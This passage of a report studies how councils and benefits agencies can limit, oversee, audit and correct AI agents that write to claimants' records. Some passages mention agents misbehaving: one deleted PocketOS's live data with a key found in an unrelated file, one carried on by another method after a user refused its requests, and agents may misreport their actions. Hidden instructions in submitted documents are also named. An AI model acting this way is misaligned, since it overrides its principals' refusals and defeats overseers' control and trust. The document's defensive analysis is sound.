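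The remedy is to give the agent no more power than the person it works for. In Tallam's design, the software records the whole chain from the person to the last agent and allows only what every member of the chain may do. If the caseworker may edit her team's files, and the agent may read every file but edit only addresses, then together they may edit only addresses in her team's files. When a claimant uploads a form, the chain starts with her, so the agent can reach only her file, even if her tenancy agreement contains a hidden passage directing it to someone else's.

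Some legitimate tasks need more access than the caseworker has. To find out whether someone has claimed twice, the agent has to search files that she is not allowed to open. The council could provide a tool that searches all the files but tells her only that there is a possible duplicate, and sends the details to the fraud team.

### What each limit stops

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
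|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Agents sharing an account, so that nobody can tell which one made a change | The log may still not show who asked for the change |
| Access tied to one case and one task | Reading or changing other files while handling this claim | A wrong entry in the right file |
| Narrow tools instead of general database access | Deleting a table, or changing many records with one command | The right tool with the wrong value |
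| Fresh authorisation for each action | Acting on a permission that no longer applies | A harmful series of permitted actions |
| Caps on volume and value | A bulk error that runs all night | Errors below the cap |
| Separation between proposing a change and committing it | One faulty component changing a record alone | Errors that both components make |

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, issued by six cyber-security agencies, recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and that systems refuse any agent or key not listed there. It also recommends that keys expire when the job ends. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live data used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. If that key had expired at the end of the task it was created for, it probably would no longer have worked.

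How well case-by-case access works depends on whether the agent has to identify the case itself. If a claimant logs in before she uploads her form, ordinary software can match the form to her file and give the agent access to that file alone, so the agent cannot put her address in a namesake's file. If the council receives a paper letter from J. Smith, the agent may have to choose between two people of that name, and it will get access to the file it chooses even if that is the wrong one.

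Checking an agent's authorisation before each write matters when a case changes while the agent is working on it. If an agent opened a file at 11.50 and the office froze the case for an appeal at noon, the check would stop the agent from closing it. The same check would not stop an agent that asks a claimant for a document, sets a one-day deadline and closes the case when she misses it, because each of those steps is permitted. To prevent that, the software has to take the earlier steps into account.

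Caps are crude, but they are easy to implement and can limit the damage from bulk errors. In the earlier example of a rare bulk event, an agent overwrote 20,000 account numbers in a night. A cap of 300 account changes an hour would have limited the damage to 3,000 accounts over ten hours, or to 300 if reaching the cap also stopped the agent and alerted someone. Caps on value do less for ordinary errors, which are often small. In Bank-World, a simulated bank customer ended up $344.20 short, an amount below almost any limit that would allow normal refunds.

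Under separation of duties, an old accounting practice, the clerk who prepares a payment cannot also release it. The agencies suggest separate roles for agents that read, coordinate and act. They recommend requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human approver when the stakes are high. If two agents each missed 40 per cent of errors independently, only 16 per cent would get past both. But two copies of one model may well misread a smudged digit in the same way. A check from a different source, such as the bank's confirmation of the account holder's name, is therefore more useful than a second agent's review.

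The agencies also advise that the office, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that agents should be unable to change their own permissions or write to the logs. These rules are meant for agents that respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the task. Conventional software doesn't do this, so it wouldn't need them.

### What agent permission systems offer in practice

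Hardly any of the 21 agent permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed account for someone like the caseworker who looked up her former husband. In nearly all of them, the threat is the agent itself, which may follow injected text or make something up. Only one system's threat model includes a malicious user among several who share an agent, and six systems don't define a threat model.

Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow this only between sessions. A council would need to change or withdraw permissions immediately when a caseworker changes teams. The review covers permissions that individual users set. It left out systems in which an organisation sets one policy for everybody, some of which might suit a council better.

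Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for a tool, and it still created an email draft without asking, apparently because an AI reviewer had approved the action. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way to withdraw access to a folder once a user had granted it. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail freely in its remote browser, although the ordinary chat mode asked for approval. Suppliers may have changed these products since, but a council should still check that an "approval" setting makes the agent wait for a person.

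### How often people catch a bad action

The most detailed figures on approval come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether people were reading the requests, an outside research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

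The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check by an AI system blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so adding human approval after the check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

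Anthropic was about to make the automated check the default, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers were also working on someone else's code in a test environment, and an official who is accountable for a claimant's rent may read more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a wrong account number is harder to spot because it looks like any other. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

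What an approval request shows also affects what people catch. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They may have rejected plans only because they wanted something different, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. An approval screen in a benefits office should therefore show that the change will cut the weekly award from £140 to £95, not just that the income field will change.

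Better review screens may not be enough to stop wrongful actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced silent defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects, partly because they ran only general checks. A benefits officer would make a similar mistake by confirming that an address exists without opening the tenancy agreement.

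Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One software worker interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another method. An office that relies on approval needs software that blocks the refused result as well as the refused command.

### What approval costs

The council's agent makes 5,000 writes a day, of which 25 are wrong. The number of wrong writes an official stops depends on how many writes she must check. The table uses the 13.6 per cent figure for quick approval. Its other assumptions come from *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), which simulates checks on American food-assistance cases before payment. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a reviewer who searches part of a case needs ten minutes and has a 50 per cent chance of correcting its errors. A reviewer who checks a specific problem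 flagged by an AI system needs five minutes and corrects 80 per cent of real errors. In the simulation, the AI system flags 80 per cent of the errors it could detect from the documents.

| Arrangement | Items reviewed per day | Staff needed, at seven hours a day | Wrong writes stopped, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every write in one minute | 5,000 | 12 | 3 |
| Check every write for ten minutes | 5,000 | 119 | 12 or 13 |
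| Check AI flags, with 5 false alarms | 25 | 1, for two hours | 16 |
| Check AI flags, with false alarms on 5 per cent of correct writes | 269 | 3 | 16, or 3 if reviewers stop reading |

If errors take 90 days to correct, quick approval leaves about 1,940 standing wrong records, and careful review of the flags leaves 810.

The third row is probably too optimistic for this council. Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80 per cent of flags are real errors, which is more plausible in food assistance, where mistakes are common. To match that rate with only 25 errors in 5,000 writes, the flagging system could raise a false alarm on only one correct write in a thousand. In the last row, 93 per cent of flags are false, and reviewers who dismiss flag after flag may start to dismiss the real ones. The flagging system may also repeat the agent's misreadings if both use the same model.

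*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so an agent that refers five actions a day to a person can be safer than one that refers five hundred. Several companies have reached a similar view. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft told the American government that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. But someone has to know in advance which actions those are. An address change may look minor, but a wrong one can send a notice with an appeal deadline to the wrong flat.

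### Officials and algorithmic advice

Public bodies had trouble with human oversight long before language models. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that one of their two flaws is that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. London police officers, for example, judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people whom the tool recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

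This leads to the other flaw, which is that a policy promising human oversight lets an agency adopt a bad algorithm with a clear conscience. When the algorithm fails, the blame falls on the front-line worker who approved the result. Laws against "solely" automated decisions also give agencies a reason to add a person who approves decisions in name only. Michigan later overturned nearly half of the fraud findings its investigators had handled, which fits this criticism.

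The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there who take calls about possible abuse or neglect use a statistical risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

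These workers had heard the call, could look up the family's records, and knew that the score was only one factor in the decision. An official who approves an agent's writes often sees only what the agent shows her. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that researchers have mostly found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence, in tasks with a knowable right answer, and distrust of algorithms mostly in forecasts about people. Copying a rent or an account number has a knowable right answer, so the Allegheny result may overstate how well human approval of an agent's writes would work.

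In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) found both tendencies in the same people. They gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 difficult questions about food assistance, and showed some of them suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled. The caseworkers got 49 per cent right without suggestions and 76 per cent right with a chatbot that was correct at least 96 per cent of the time, so they still rejected many correct answers. Wrong suggestions cut their accuracy on easy questions by two-thirds.

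A tool can therefore improve an office's work on average while its staff remain poor at catching the tool's errors. Rejecting good suggestions in an approval queue also does harm. If an official rejects a claimant's genuine new account number, her rent money goes to her closed account.

Two changes to the approval step might help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Refusing a change should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. For account numbers, the official could type the number from the letter before seeing the agent's version, and software could compare the two. This takes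 perhaps a minute, so an office could do it for bank details but not for every change to a record.

Green proposes requiring agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they adopt the algorithm. A council could produce this evidence by planting known errors in the approval queue and having software remove any that officials approve. With 200 planted errors and a catch rate of about 50 per cent, the council could estimate the true rate to within about 7 percentage points.

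### The veterans' decision-support tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has run a large programme in which software prepares the case and staff decide it. The software, called Automated Decision Support, was introduced in December 2021. It collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. It also determines whether the claim is ready for a human rater or needs another medical examination. It is unclear from the public description whether the tool uses a language model. The department uses separate software to grant survivors' benefits, and reviews that software with a weaker checklist than it uses for staff.

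KSL, an American news outlet, published an investigation of the tool by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. The department counted more than 66,000 errors in gathering evidence for claims in fiscal 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal 2026. The department replied that there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. Its spokesperson said that veterans had asked for four times as many higher-level reviews in 2026 as in 2020, so reviewers found more errors.

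This explanation accounts for much of the rise. The department counts these errors only when a veteran appeals. If the number of reviews quadrupled and nothing else changed, errors would grow from 66,000 to about 264,000, which would account for three-quarters of the increase. Volume explains less if the number of reviews had already grown by 2021, when the error count starts.

But the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers sent back also rose, from about 23 to 35 per cent. More reviews would raise that share only if the mix of cases changed, for example because veterans with stronger cases became more likely to appeal. Reviewers may also have become stricter. The department did not address the rising share when The Beam asked about it.

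The tool may have contributed. Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed important details. In a 2025 case, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's records. The department had denied his asthma claim without giving him an asthma examination. A rater who relies on the summary can't weigh evidence it leaves out, even though she formally makes the decision.

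None of this shows how many errors the tool caused, because the department's figures don't distinguish automated errors from human ones. A senior official testified that accuracy was close to 94 per cent in a sample of claims. That is compatible with the 35 per cent figure, since people who appeal are more likely to have received a wrong decision. The department could measure the tool's effect by comparing similar claims handled with and without it. It has good reason to do so soon, because it plans to use the tool on 90 per cent of claims by the end of 2027.

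### Should agents do only low-risk work?

Because of these weaknesses, the six agencies recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They argue that until testing methods and standards mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process is needed at all. A council that stopped asking for a tenancy agreement after every move would have fewer documents for an agent to misread.

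The case for wider use of agents starts from how badly the present system works. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites American figures showing that, as of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for the outcome of a disability appeal, and an estimated 7 per cent died waiting. Estimated error rates in one federal workers' compensation system were 20 to 40 per cent, and 44 per cent of food-assistance denials were incorrect. If that last figure includes procedural faults such as a defective notice, fewer of those people were entitled to benefits than it suggests. Even then, an agent could improve on the present system without being perfect.

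Much of the evidence for AI in benefits work concerns systems that don't write to records. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, reviewing cases by risk score alone would cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags, but people confirm and correct every error. The simulation also assumes a level of AI accuracy that Chohlas-Wood describes as largely unproven. The chatbot that helped caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study only gave advice. An office could get most of these benefits without letting an agent change any records.

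Speed is the better argument for letting agents decide. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit. Staff take eight weeks to decide and wrongly refuse 50 of them, while an agent decides the same day and wrongly refuses 80. If a wrong refusal takes 26 weeks to overturn, the 1,000 people go without the benefit for a total of 9,300 weeks when staff decide (1,000 × 8 + 50 × 26) and 2,080 weeks when the agent decides (80 × 26). The agent's 30 extra refusals outweigh the time it saves only if a wrong refusal takes more than about 267 weeks, or just over five years, to overturn.

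That is within the range of the veterans' appeals, and people who never appeal may lose the benefit for good. The calculation also counts every week equally, although back payments can make up for much of an eight-week wait. So the case for speed depends heavily on how quickly the office can find and correct a wrong decision.

An office can keep most of the speed by letting the agent grant clear cases and pass the rest to staff, as the survivors' benefits software does. In the example, 920 people would receive their benefit the same day and 80 would wait eight weeks. The agent would still pay some people who weren't entitled, as that software did, so the office would need to cap the value of each award and check bank details separately. The agencies' advice would rule out these automatic awards, which seems too strict where delay does serious harm. The advice is much easier to defend for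 refusals, debts and accusations of fraud, because a wrong decision can do the claimant far more harm than a few more weeks of waiting usually would.

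## Can a wrong record be found and undone?

An office can correct a wrong record only after somebody notices it, and many of an agent's errors trigger no alert. Once the error is found, restoring the old value may take a minute, but undoing what other people did because of the wrong one can take months.

Suppose a claimant moves to a flat that costs £950 a month, and the council's agent misreads her tenancy agreement and records the rent as £590. Her housing benefit is now too low. The council has to discover the error, find out what the agent did, correct the file and pay her the missing money.

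### Four qualities of a sound record

The records management standard *Information and documentation* (ISO 15489, 2016) treats records as evidence of what an organisation has done as well as a source of information. It names four qualities of records that an organisation should protect. The definitions below follow the Digital Preservation Coalition.

| Quality | Meaning | How an agent's write can damage it |
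|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The record is what it appears to be, and comes from the person and time shown on it | The agent saves a note through a caseworker's account, so she appears to be the author |
| Reliability | The record is a full and accurate account of the facts | The agent enters £590 instead of £950 |
| Integrity | The record is complete and unaltered, and staff can trace any authorised change | The agent rewrites a case note and drops the line "medical evidence received" |
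| Usability | Staff can find the record, and others related to it, when they need it | The agent files the tenancy agreement under a namesake |

The misread rent damages only reliability. Access controls and protected logs mainly defend authenticity and integrity, so they won't reveal the error, but they affect how easily the council can repair it. If the file still shows the earlier rent and the document behind the change, an official can correct the figure in minutes. If the agent overwrote a case note and no earlier version exists, the council may be unable to restore it.

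### How wrong writes come to light

The council can find some errors by reconciliation, which means comparing its records with a source that got its information separately. For example, it could ask landlords what rent they charge. This works for facts that another organisation has its own reason to get right, but not for facts only the claimant knows, such as whether her son has moved out. The council can also compare the agent's reports with the system's own logs, as the Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends. This would expose an agent that describes a change in a note but never makes it.

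Anomaly checks look for unusual or incomplete records, such as a rent far below the local average or a closed case with no decision. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026), published in August by the inspector general for US veterans' affairs, provides good evidence of how much such a check finds. It covers cases in which VA staff, not an AI system, had proposed to cut or stop a veteran's disability payments. About 27,100 such cases closed in 2024, and an estimated 1,100 of them had no date for a final decision.

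A simple database query can find cases with a missing date, and 128 of the 138 undated cases that the reviewers sampled contained an error. But undated cases made up only about 1,000 of the estimated 9,300 cases with errors, so the query would have missed about eight in nine of them.

Complaints can reveal errors that no query would find, but people who gain from an error have little reason to report it. In one VA OIG case, staff proposed cutting a veteran's lung cancer rating from 100 to 30 per cent, then closed the case by mistake without doing so. VA overpaid the veteran by about $43,000 over 16 months.

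People who lose money may also stay silent. The letter may have gone to an old address, or the claimant may be too ill to read it or may not know the language well. Someone with an uncertain immigration status may not want to draw the office's attention. These people are probably the least likely to complain, and many of them can't afford to lose the money. In Michigan, most of the fraud findings were wrong, but only about 7 per cent of all the findings reached an appeal.

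Random sampling can find errors that nobody has complained about. If a share *p* of writes is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* writes contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the council would need to sample 598 writes to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error.

| What the council wants, with 95 per cent confidence | Writes to check |
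|---|---|
| To find at least one error if 0.5 per cent of writes are wrong | 598 |
| The same, if the reviewer notices only half the errors | 1,197 |
| To find at least one error if 0.2 per cent of writes are wrong | 1,497 |
| To estimate a rate of 0.5 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points | About 19,100 |

The third row fits the council in the earlier example, whose agent gets 0.5 per cent of writes wrong but whose checks stop 60 per cent of those errors. Checking 598 writes at ten minutes each takes about 100 hours. If the reviewer finds three errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5 per cent, so a sample of this size is better for detecting a problem than for comparing two agents.

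The council can learn more by sampling suspicious cases more heavily, as VA OIG did, provided it adjusts its results for the oversampling. VA OIG found errors in 69 per cent of the 229 cases it sampled, but estimated that 34 per cent of all cases contained an error.

Sampling also leaves most wrong records in place. If the agent makes 150,000 writes in a month and 750 are wrong, a sample of 598 will contain about three of them. Staff then have to work out what those three have in common, perhaps one landlord's confusing form, and search for other files that share it.

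### What the audit trail has to hold

Suppose a reviewer finds the £590 rent and wants to know what happened. The claimant's old flat cost £700. The audit trail should contain at least the following:

| Entry | In this case | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Prior value | £700 | Restoring the file if the whole change was a mistake |
| Source document | The tenancy agreement and page that the agent read | Comparing the entry with the evidence |
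| Instruction | The council's standing instructions that day and the claimant's request | Telling a bad instruction from a misreading |
| Model and version | The exact model that read the agreement | Finding other writes by the same model |
| Tool call | The request to set the rent to £590, and the system's reply | Confirming what the agent did and whether it worked |
| Approver | The official's name and what her screen showed, or "none" | Finding out whether anyone saw the figure |

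The trail should also give the time and the legal authority for the change, and list every office that received the new rent. Conventional software should record all this, because an agent could leave out or misstate its own actions. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. It warns that complete logs of an agent's work are long and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find. A short entry for each write, linked to the full log, would be easier to search.

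Australian guidance conflicts somewhat on how much weight to give an agent's own explanation. In June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added advice on agents to the government's AI standard. The addendum, *Whole of AI lifecycle*, suggests documenting an agent's reasoning by prompting it to "think step-by-step" and saving the resulting text, known as its chain of thought. The cyber-security agencies also want organisations to monitor this reasoning, but warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions.

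An agent's explanation of a change it made to a record is weak evidence, as are its stated reasons for a decision. If it misread the rent in an agreement as £590, it will probably repeat the mistake when it explains the change. If someone asks a month later, it will have no memory of its earlier processing beyond any notes the software kept, so it can only construct a plausible reason. Rerunning the case may not help either, because the model may read the figure correctly the next time.

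The reasoning text can still give an investigator a lead. If the agent wrote that the tenancy agreement contained an instruction to change the claimant's income, the investigator should check the document for hidden text. The investigator then needs the document and the tool call to prove what happened.

### What national archives ask agencies to keep

National archives have only begun to deal with records made by agents. The September 2026 version of the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* has no specific guidance on them yet. But it states that agencies have a greater need to keep evidence of an agent's actions, and of the instructions and prompts behind them, because agents can act autonomously.

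For chatbots, the same archive recommends keeping much less. It considers most prompt and response logs low-value and wants agencies to delete them routinely, because keeping them too long exposes sensitive information and slows responses to freedom-of-information requests. This is sensible for a tool that helps staff draft emails. But a council that connects its chatbot to the benefits system could easily leave the old deletion setting in place and lose the evidence of every change the chatbot makes to a record.

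The archive is stricter about AI built into systems that make decisions. An agency may need to keep the inputs, instructions, logs and test records. If the technology limits how much of this evidence the agency can keep, the agency should reconsider whether the technology is suitable.

American guidance leaves more to each agency. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* is a memo dated 21 August 2026, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). It lists five common uses of AI, none of which involves an agent that changes a record: research, summarising, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising documents.

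According to the memo, an audit trail doesn't become a federal record just because an agency keeps it in the AI system. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. Until then, the agency can delete it without an approved retention schedule. This rule works poorly for agents because an error may come to light months after the agent changed the record, when the agency has already deleted the log.

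However, the memo's general tests support keeping the log. The tests are whether the agency relied on the material in a decision or must keep it to meet legal obligations, and agencies' policies must also protect the rights of the people affected. An agency could reasonably conclude that the log of a write to someone's benefits file is a federal record from the start. It should also be careful with "intermediary" records, which agencies may destroy once they have created the next record. The text an agent extracts from a tenancy agreement could be the only evidence of where £950 became £590, even if it seems to be an intermediary record.

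Archives New Zealand's *Atamai hangahanga me ngā mauhanga tūmatanui* and Public Record Office Victoria, an Australian state archive, also advise public bodies to document the technology that helped produce a record. For an AI agent that handles benefits claims, a sensible minimum would be to keep the evidence for as long as the claimant can challenge the decision.

### Restoring the data

Version history is one of several ways a record system can restore data. It keeps every earlier value of a field and the dates on which each one applied, so an official can look up the £700 rent and see when it changed. This works well for single fields but less well for merged files. The history can show what the twin sisters' files contained before the agent merged them, but somebody still has to decide which sister each later letter belongs to.

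A backup is a copy of the whole database at one moment, and it is most useful after a bulk error. Suppose the agent overwrites 20,000 account numbers in a night and staff notice two days later. If they replace the database with the backup, they also lose about 10,000 ordinary writes made since the backup. It is safer to load the backup on a separate computer and copy back only the damaged fields, leaving out any that claimants have since changed.

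Backups also expire. If the council keeps them for 30 days and errors take 90 days on average to correct, the backup with the correct record will often be gone. The agent's account must not have access to the backups either, because the agent could delete them along with the live database, as one did at PocketOS.

Accountants correct a ledger by adding compensating entries, without erasing anything. If the council has paid £50 too much, it adds an entry for minus £50 and leaves the original visible. To correct the wrong rent, it would add an entry for £950 from the date of the move and keep the £590 entry, marked as wrong. Anyone who later asks why the claimant received so little in July can then see which rent figure the council was using at the time.

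A correction that removes this history can cause another error. In one VA case, staff ended a veteran's 10 per cent rating for arthritis because VA had granted it by mistake. The summary sheet should have shown that rating from May 2023 to August 2024, but it showed only a rating of zero from August 2024. If VA later backdates another benefit to that period, staff may overlook the 10 per cent rating and pay the veteran too little.

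### The Police National Computer deletion

In 2021, a routine meant to remove records that British police could no longer lawfully keep also deleted records they needed. It ran on the Police National Computer, the main store of UK criminal records. The cause was a single coding error, and no AI agent was involved.

The Home Office's *Independent Review Summary of Lessons Learned Report* (2021) found that the routine wrongly deleted the records of 112,697 people on 9 January. Other police databases lost 26,329 DNA records and 195 full sets of fingerprints. BBC News' *Deleted police records were on outdated 1970s IT system* puts the number of deleted offence records at 209,550. The deletion removed the entire records of 15,089 people, according to PublicTechnology's *Investigations may lack data during three-month process to restore 200,000 police records*. None of the offences had led to a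 conviction.

The computer's own team did not fully understand what had happened until Monday. By then, staff at the fingerprint and DNA databases had intervened, and the reviewers could not tell when the team would have noticed without them. The department had also wrongly given the all-clear after the first alert. Police forces received a list of the affected records on 7 February, four weeks after the deletion.

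The review expected restoration to take 15 weeks. On 24 May, the policing minister announced that all the deleted data had been recovered, more than 99 per cent of it from the main computer and on schedule (Malthouse, 2021). The work was probably slow partly because staff had to avoid restoring records that the police had no right to keep. Matthew Rycroft, the Home Office's most senior official, told the UK Parliament that the incident had also left some data in place that should have been deleted.

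The reviewers found no sign that anyone had been harmed or escaped justice. But they reported on 19 March, while the restoration was still under way, and recommended more work to establish the full harm. A February search for a DNA profile that the routine had deleted would have found nothing, and restoring the profile in April would not repeat the search.

An agent's errors could be harder to reverse than deletions by a single faulty routine, because the agent's misreadings are scattered and staff have no simple way to list the damaged files.

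Some of the review's advice also applies to agents. The reviewers suggested investigating a deletion limit that would automatically suspend a process. They also wanted a fresh risk assessment every four weeks for any approved change that had not yet run, because staff had installed the faulty routine in February 2020 but had not run it until that November. During such a gap, a supplier can change an agent by updating its model, without the council doing anything.

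### What a restored database leaves undone

Even when an office restores every original value, people may already have acted on the wrong ones. If the agent sent a claimant's letter to her former husband, he will still know where she lives after the office corrects the address. A tenant who fell behind with her rent can receive the missing benefit later, but by then she may have lost the flat. If the agent overpaid a claimant, she has probably spent the money, so the correction puts her in debt. If an agent wrongly marks an arrest warrant as active, someone may spend a night in a cell before the office clears the entry.

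The council has to deal separately with copies held by other bodies. It has to know who received the wrong value, tell each of them and ask what they did with it. A tax office that corrects its copy of an income figure may still have to withdraw a penalty it imposed because of the wrong figure.

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by reversibility, among other things. The council should consider everything that follows a change to a record, since a new bank account number is easy to change back only until the next payment run. The council can often keep an action reversible by delaying its effects. For example, it could hold new account numbers for a few days and write to the claimant at her old address before it pays anyone. A delay would be harder to justify if she had no other account and needed the money that week.

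### When a correction needs its own notice

When an error has given someone too much, the law may prevent the office from correcting it immediately. Before VA cuts a veteran's disability payments, it must explain the proposed change in writing and give the veteran 60 days to submit evidence. VA adds five days for the evidence to reach its staff. The veteran can also ask for a hearing. If the letter gives the wrong reason or omits one of these rights, VA has to send a new one and wait another 65 days.

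VA OIG estimated that in about 4,000 of the 27,100 cases closed in 2024, staff had acted without giving sufficient notice. In one, VA cut a veteran's rating for a heart condition from 100 to 10 per cent because of a mistake in an earlier decision, but the letter said the condition had improved. A veteran who received that letter might send medical evidence that the condition had not improved, which wouldn't address VA's actual reason. Even if 10 per cent was the right rating, VA had underpaid this veteran by about $26,600, and the shortfall would grow by $2,200 a month until VA gave proper notice.

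In about 5,900 of the 9,300 cases with errors, VA was correcting an earlier clear and unmistakable error, usually its own. VA OIG doesn't report how many such corrections VA made in total, so these figures don't give an error rate for corrections. Managers had to approve each proposed correction but often didn't see the final decision, and most of the mistakes in dates and summary sheets came after their approval.

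VA OIG estimated that the resulting overpayments and underpayments totaled at least $16.9 million. Its best estimate was $36.2 million, with a wide margin of error. By June 2026, VA had resolved 184 of the 191 errors the reviewers found. But the reviewers had read only a sample, so most of the estimated 9,300 faulty cases remained unresolved. VA agreed to create an automated report to find proposals without a final decision, but its published plan doesn't include a search for the other faulty cases.

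A benefits agent could create the same kind of backlog. Suppose ten wrong writes a day get past the council's checks and five of them raise someone's award. If the council had to wait 65 days before correcting each of those five, on top of the 90 days errors already take, it would have another 325 uncorrected records at any time. Software could restore the old amounts in seconds, but the council would still have to wait out each claimant's notice period.

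Letting the agent skip the wait would be a mistake, because the correction may itself be wrong and the claimant may be the only person with the document that proves it. The council can instead send the notice on the day it finds the error and have an official check that the letter gives the real reason, so that the 65 days don't have to start again.

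## Which failures should rank first?

In a benefits agency, small errors in claimants' files probably do the most harm in an ordinary year. But a single unlawful rule applied to thousands of people could do more harm than centuries of such errors. A hypothetical agency with illustrative figures can show how to rank the two and what would reverse the ranking.

### The agency and its agent

The agency pays monthly benefits to 200,000 households. Its agent reads change-of-circumstances forms and the attached evidence, updates files and adjusts payments. It makes 5,000 writes a day, or about nine per household a year, because one form often changes several fields.

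| Step in the data flow | Trust boundary |
|---|---|
| A claimant uploads a form and evidence, or posts them to the mailroom | From the public to the agency |
| Software extracts the text and adds the agency's instructions and notes from earlier contacts | From the file to the model |
| The model requests a search, an update or a payment change | From the model to its tools |
| The tool changes the file, and payment software recalculates the award | From the tools to the record system |
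| Money goes to the bank, and copies of the data go to the tax office and the housing department | From the agency to other organisations |
| The supplier updates the model, and managers edit its instructions | From suppliers and staff to the agent |

A wrong sentence in the instructions can affect every case, yet the supplier and the managers are easy to leave out of such a diagram because they don't handle claimants' documents.

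| Action | Can the agency undo it? |
|---|---|
| Read a file | It can't take back information the agent has revealed |
| Change an address | Yes, but a letter may already have gone to the wrong flat |
| Change a bank account | Easily until the next payment run; after that it has to recover the money |
| Raise an award | Yes, but the claimant may then owe money she has spent |
| Lower or stop an award | It can pay the arrears, but it can't undo an eviction |
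| Merge two files | Only by sorting the entries by hand |
| Close a case | Yes, once somebody notices that the payments have stopped |
| Send a decision letter | Only with a new decision, and the first letter may have started an appeal deadline |
| Delete a file | Yes, for as long as a backup exists |

A failure can harm other people as well as the claimant. Her children depend on the same payment, and her landlord may go unpaid. A namesake could lose his award because of her form, and a caseworker may be blamed for a change he had no time to check. If the claimant has left a violent partner, one letter with her new address could put her in danger. The tax office may also penalise her for an income figure it copied from the agency.

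### Scores for six threats

For frequent errors, the agency can use the formula for standing wrong records, N = V × p × (1 − d) × T. To get the equivalent figure for a rare event, it can multiply the event's yearly probability by the number of records it would damage and the number of years they would stay wrong. For example, an event with a 1 per cent chance each year that damages 1,000 files for six months adds an average of five standing wrong records.

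The agency also needs to weight the records by severity. Here, a wrong detail or an error of a few pounds counts as 1, and a missing payment, a stolen payment or a false debt counts as 5. With these weights, one household without its money is as bad as five households with a small error for the same length of time.

| Threat | Assumed inputs | Average standing wrong records | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
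| Silent field error | 24 a day; checks catch 60%; 90 days to correct | 864 | 1 | 864 |
| Wrong-person write | 1 a day; checks catch 50%; two files each; 120 days | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| Defective mass decision | 0.2% chance a year; 20,000 households; 2 years | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Bulk deletion | 0.5% chance a year; 200,000 files; 14 days | 38 | 5 | 192 |
| Redirection by a submitted document | 100 senders a year; 24% succeed; 1 year | 24 | 5 | 120 |
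| Loss of the audit trail | 5% of writes; errors take twice as long to correct | 50 | Mixed | 79 |

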